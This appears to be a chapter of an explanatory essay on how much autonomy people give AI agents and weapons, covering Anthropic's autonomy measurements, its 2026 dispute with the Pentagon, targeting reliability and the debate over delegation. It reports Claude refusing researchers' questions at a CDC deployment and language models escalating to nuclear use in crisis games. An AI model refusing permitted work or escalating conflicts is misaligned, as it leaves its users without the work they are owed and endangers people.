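Incidents show what can go wrong, but not how often people let agents act alone. Anthropic tried to measure this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company studied its coding agent, Claude Code, and almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models.

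New users of Claude Code let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and intervening when something looked wrong. This gives the agent more autonomy, and it works only if the user notices a problem before the damage is done.

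The typical turn of independent work lasted about 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's time horizons, which measure human working time. Anthropic still concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. The models may be capable of it, but whether it would be safe depends on the errors that users were catching.

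A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by customers' agents, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About half of the activity was software engineering, where people can undo most things. This suggests that, in practice, what people let agents access limits their autonomy more than how often the agents act alone.

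The 0.8% is a share of actions, however, and agents take many of them. If an agent takes 100 actions to finish a job and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, there is a 55% chance that at least one will be. If a company's agents took 100,000 actions a day, 800 would be irreversible. Some of these will be harmless emails, but one could delete the only copy of a database. The average also combines programmers who never touch live systems with the few customers who may be using agents in medicine or finance.

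### What a company can learn from its own product

Anthropic can see how people use its models in far more detail than any outsider, and its data are good evidence of how habits change but much weaker evidence of safety. For customers' agents, Anthropic mostly saw single actions rather than whole jobs, and it used Claude to judge whether a person was involved and whether an action could be undone. A person who presses an approval button without reading still counts as involved. Anthropic also usually can't see what happened afterward, such as whether an email misled the customer who received it.

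The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. People whose agent ruined their work in the first week may have stopped using it, so those who reach 750 sessions are partly selected for good experiences or easy tasks. Their trust could be justified for their own work but a poor guide for anyone else's.

Doctronic's data have similar limits. The company can count referrals and disagreements precisely, but a patient who bleeds after a bad renewal may go to a hospital that doesn't know about Doctronic. Utah requires monthly reports and has started having outsiders check the company's figures. To find harm that the company and its reviewers missed, those outsiders would also need the patients' hospital records, including those of patients who never returned for a second refill.

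## Fully autonomous weapons

An army can overrule or replace a supplier that thinks its own product is too unreliable. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI models in fully autonomous weapons, saying the models were not reliable enough. The dispute that followed is a good test of whether such an objection limits what people delegate to AI.

### What counts as autonomous

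The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without any further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only specific targets or groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A drone sent to destroy a particular column of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

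| How the weapon works | Category in the directive | Special senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier picks a tank and a missile homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship while a sailor watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Software finds and attacks tanks while a soldier watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
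| Software finds and attacks tanks with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes |

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses "fully autonomous" for weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, which seems to cover only the last row. He supports partly autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine". In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

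### Directive 3000.09 and the January memo

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. According to the think tank CNAS (2023), the quoted phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticizes the directive for leaving the phrase ambiguous. A commander might satisfy the rule by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon, and then letting it select its own targets.

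Much of the directive is about reliability. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, which should catch some cases of forgetting. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it sets no maximum error rate.

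In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09, but it changes the priorities around it. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Because the directive is department policy rather than statute, the board could perhaps waive parts of it.

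The memo also calls for the military to have the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to find out what a new model does worse than the old one. It gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, a requirement that led to the conflict with Anthropic.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms of use always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). However, Anthropic could not see how the defense department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic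 agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei answered two days later that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He acknowledged that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. Companies seldom gain by calling their own product unreliable, which makes the claim somewhat more credible, although a reputation for caution also has commercial value. Amodei gave no error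 rate for targeting and no rate that Anthropic would accept, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

The Pentagon's public position sounded similar. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But launching a weapon that then finds its targets on its own is arguably human involvement, so this statement does not rule out everything Anthropic refused to support. The two sides also disagreed about who should set the limit. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations, while Amodei said the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

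On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he signed on March 3.

### Two courts and two kinds of unreliability

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the first law covered sabotage by an adversary, not a disagreement over contract terms. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers a risk from "any person", not just an adversary. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

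The department can therefore still exclude Claude from its contracts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

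The government also argued from reliability, but whereas Anthropic feared that AI would attack the wrong people, the department feared that Claude would refuse a task in the middle of an operation and people would die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had found that incident less persuasive. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

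An autonomous weapon could obey an improper order or refuse a proper one. Both failures matter, and reducing one can increase the other. If developers train a model to refuse whenever an order looks doubtful, it will probably refuse some proper orders too.

The department also warned that Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The California court found no support for this in the record. Claude's weights do not change after deployment, and the department can test each new model before using it.

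### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the contract bars using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites the 2023 directive's requirement for rigorous testing.

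This clause protects less than it seems to, because the directive requires appropriate human judgment rather than human control of each attack. An autonomous weapon that passed the department's reviews might not violate it. A technical limit may matter more. OpenAI does not supply its models for "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data center, but such a model could still select targets for drones that remain connected.

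### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's objection limited what it would sell, but did not persuade the department to adopt the same limit. Hegseth could point to other suppliers, and the department soon had a contract with one. There is no public evidence that the department has let a frontier language model choose and attack targets on its own. But the department says it does not want weapons without human involvement, so this restraint may not be the result of Anthropic's refusal.

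The military is preparing to use autonomous systems on a larger scale. On September 30, Hegseth ordered officials to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that officials want to pick a leader for the president to nominate by early January, but that support in Congress is doubtful. The command would not itself change the rules on human judgment.

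Congress could make the limits firmer. A provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defense bill would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Negotiators are still working on the final bill. If the provision becomes law, Hegseth's new board cannot waive it, because the board has no power over statutes. If the provision doesn't become law, supporters may try again after January 3, when Democrats take control of both houses.

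### Why targeting is hard to delegate

An enemy wants targeting software to fail and may capture a drone to practice against, much as the Go adversaries trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The enemy can also make the software less accurate without fooling it.

Suppose software recognizes 99% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. On a test range where half the trucks are military, 99% of the targets it picks are military. On a busy road where one truck in 100 is military, it picks about 99 military trucks and 99 civilian ones out of every 10,000, so half of its targets are civilian. An enemy can cause this by sending supplies along roads that civilians use. Confining the weapon to an area with almost no civilians would prevent many of these errors, just as confining Waymo's cars to certain streets prevents crashes.

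Realistic test data are scarce. Even 300 error-free test attacks would show only that the error rate is probably below 1% under the conditions tested. Combat provides more data, but often nobody investigates who died, so an army may count a strike that killed the wrong people as a success.

An attack on the wrong person also can't be undone, so checking afterward can help only the next potential victim. A drone can usually stop safely by not attacking, but this works only if its software detects its own uncertainty.

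Keeping a person in the loop may not help much if that person has little time to decide. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. Review can be hasty even when there is no emergency. In 2024, the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person marked as a target by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the report and said that analysts examined targets independently. If +972 is right, Lavender was close to choosing targets on its own, even though it looked only partly autonomous on paper.

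These difficulties are much smaller for software that defends a ship against missiles, so no single reliability limit applies to all weapons. Few civilian objects fly toward a ship the way a missile does, and a missile could sink the ship before a person approves firing. Navies have used guns that can fire automatically in this role since the 1980s.

### Language models in simulated crises

Amodei's claim was about frontier systems such as Claude, but drones usually recognize targets with much smaller vision networks. Large language models are more likely to sort intelligence, suggest targets or plan operations. One project in Hegseth's memo would develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Such agents' judgment in a crisis is therefore important, even if a person gives the final order.

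In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, however badly it was losing. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline.

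The result is a reason not to let these models make such decisions, but it is not a forecast of what they would do in a real war. The models were playing a game with no real victims and may have treated it as a game. They had also learned from much strategic theory and fiction in which crises escalate. Payne had no human players for comparison, and a human leader facing a deadline might also become more aggressive. Newer models have since replaced all three.

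In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario significantly affected their choices. Neither experiment tested whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian.

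### The case for delegating anyway

An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. An army that insists on human approval may then lose the drone, or send soldiers to do a more dangerous job. In Ukraine, both sides have partly avoided this problem by steering drones through long fiber-optic cables. A semi-autonomous drone can also lock onto a target its operator chose before the link failed. Jamming is therefore a stronger argument for full autonomy when a weapon must search for moving targets far beyond the reach of a cable.

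People also make terrible targeting mistakes. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, after the operators watched the wrong car for hours. Software that made fewer such mistakes would save lives. But nobody has a reliable error rate for human targeting, so showing that software is better is as hard as showing that it is worse.

Waiting for approval can also be deadly. Suppose a ship has a crew of 300 and waiting adds a 10% chance of losing everyone aboard in a real attack. Waiting then causes 30 deaths on average. If a false alarm could lead the ship to shoot down an airliner with 100 people aboard, the cost rule would let the software act alone even if it added nearly three such mistakes in every ten alarms. This assumes that every alarm is a real attack. If only one in 1,000 is real, waiting causes an average of 0.03 deaths per alarm,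 and the threshold falls to three mistakes in 10,000 alarms. The argument for speed is therefore strong in battle but much weaker during a tense peace.

The most influential argument for fully autonomous weapons is that an opponent may adopt them first. If one side's weapons react in seconds while the other side waits for a human decision, the slower side may lose. Each side then has a reason to delegate decisions to its systems before they are ready, even if both would be safer waiting. Companies face similar pressure, because a supplier that refuses to provide such weapons can lose the contract to one that agrees.

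An opponent's rush to deploy autonomous weapons does not make anyone's weapons more reliable. A weapon that attacks its own troops or is fooled by cheap decoys gives little advantage, so armies have their own reasons to demand reliability. If both sides delegate decisions to their weapons, the systems may also react to each other in ways that neither side tested, and escalate before anyone can intervene. Competition is a better reason to invest in research and in defenses against fast attacks than to deploy an untested weapon.

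### Objections that reliability cannot answer

Amodei's main objection would no longer apply if testing showed that a weapon made few enough mistakes and someone built the proper oversight that he says does not yet exist. Other opponents would still object to a weapon that never hit the wrong target. They argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, and that killing people by algorithm violates their dignity. Some also fear that a ruler with an army of machines would no longer need soldiers, who can refuse to fire on their own people; more reliable weapons would increase that danger.

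The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Better software could answer the legal objection that machines do this badly, but it will not be enough if the law requires a human to make the judgment. Better software may not solve the problem of responsibility either. A court can punish a commander who releases a weapon recklessly, but if a carefully tested weapon kills the wrong person once in 10,000 attacks, there may be nobody to blame for that death.

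Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called on governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those designed to attack people. Better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but the second would still apply if the weapon were designed to attack people.
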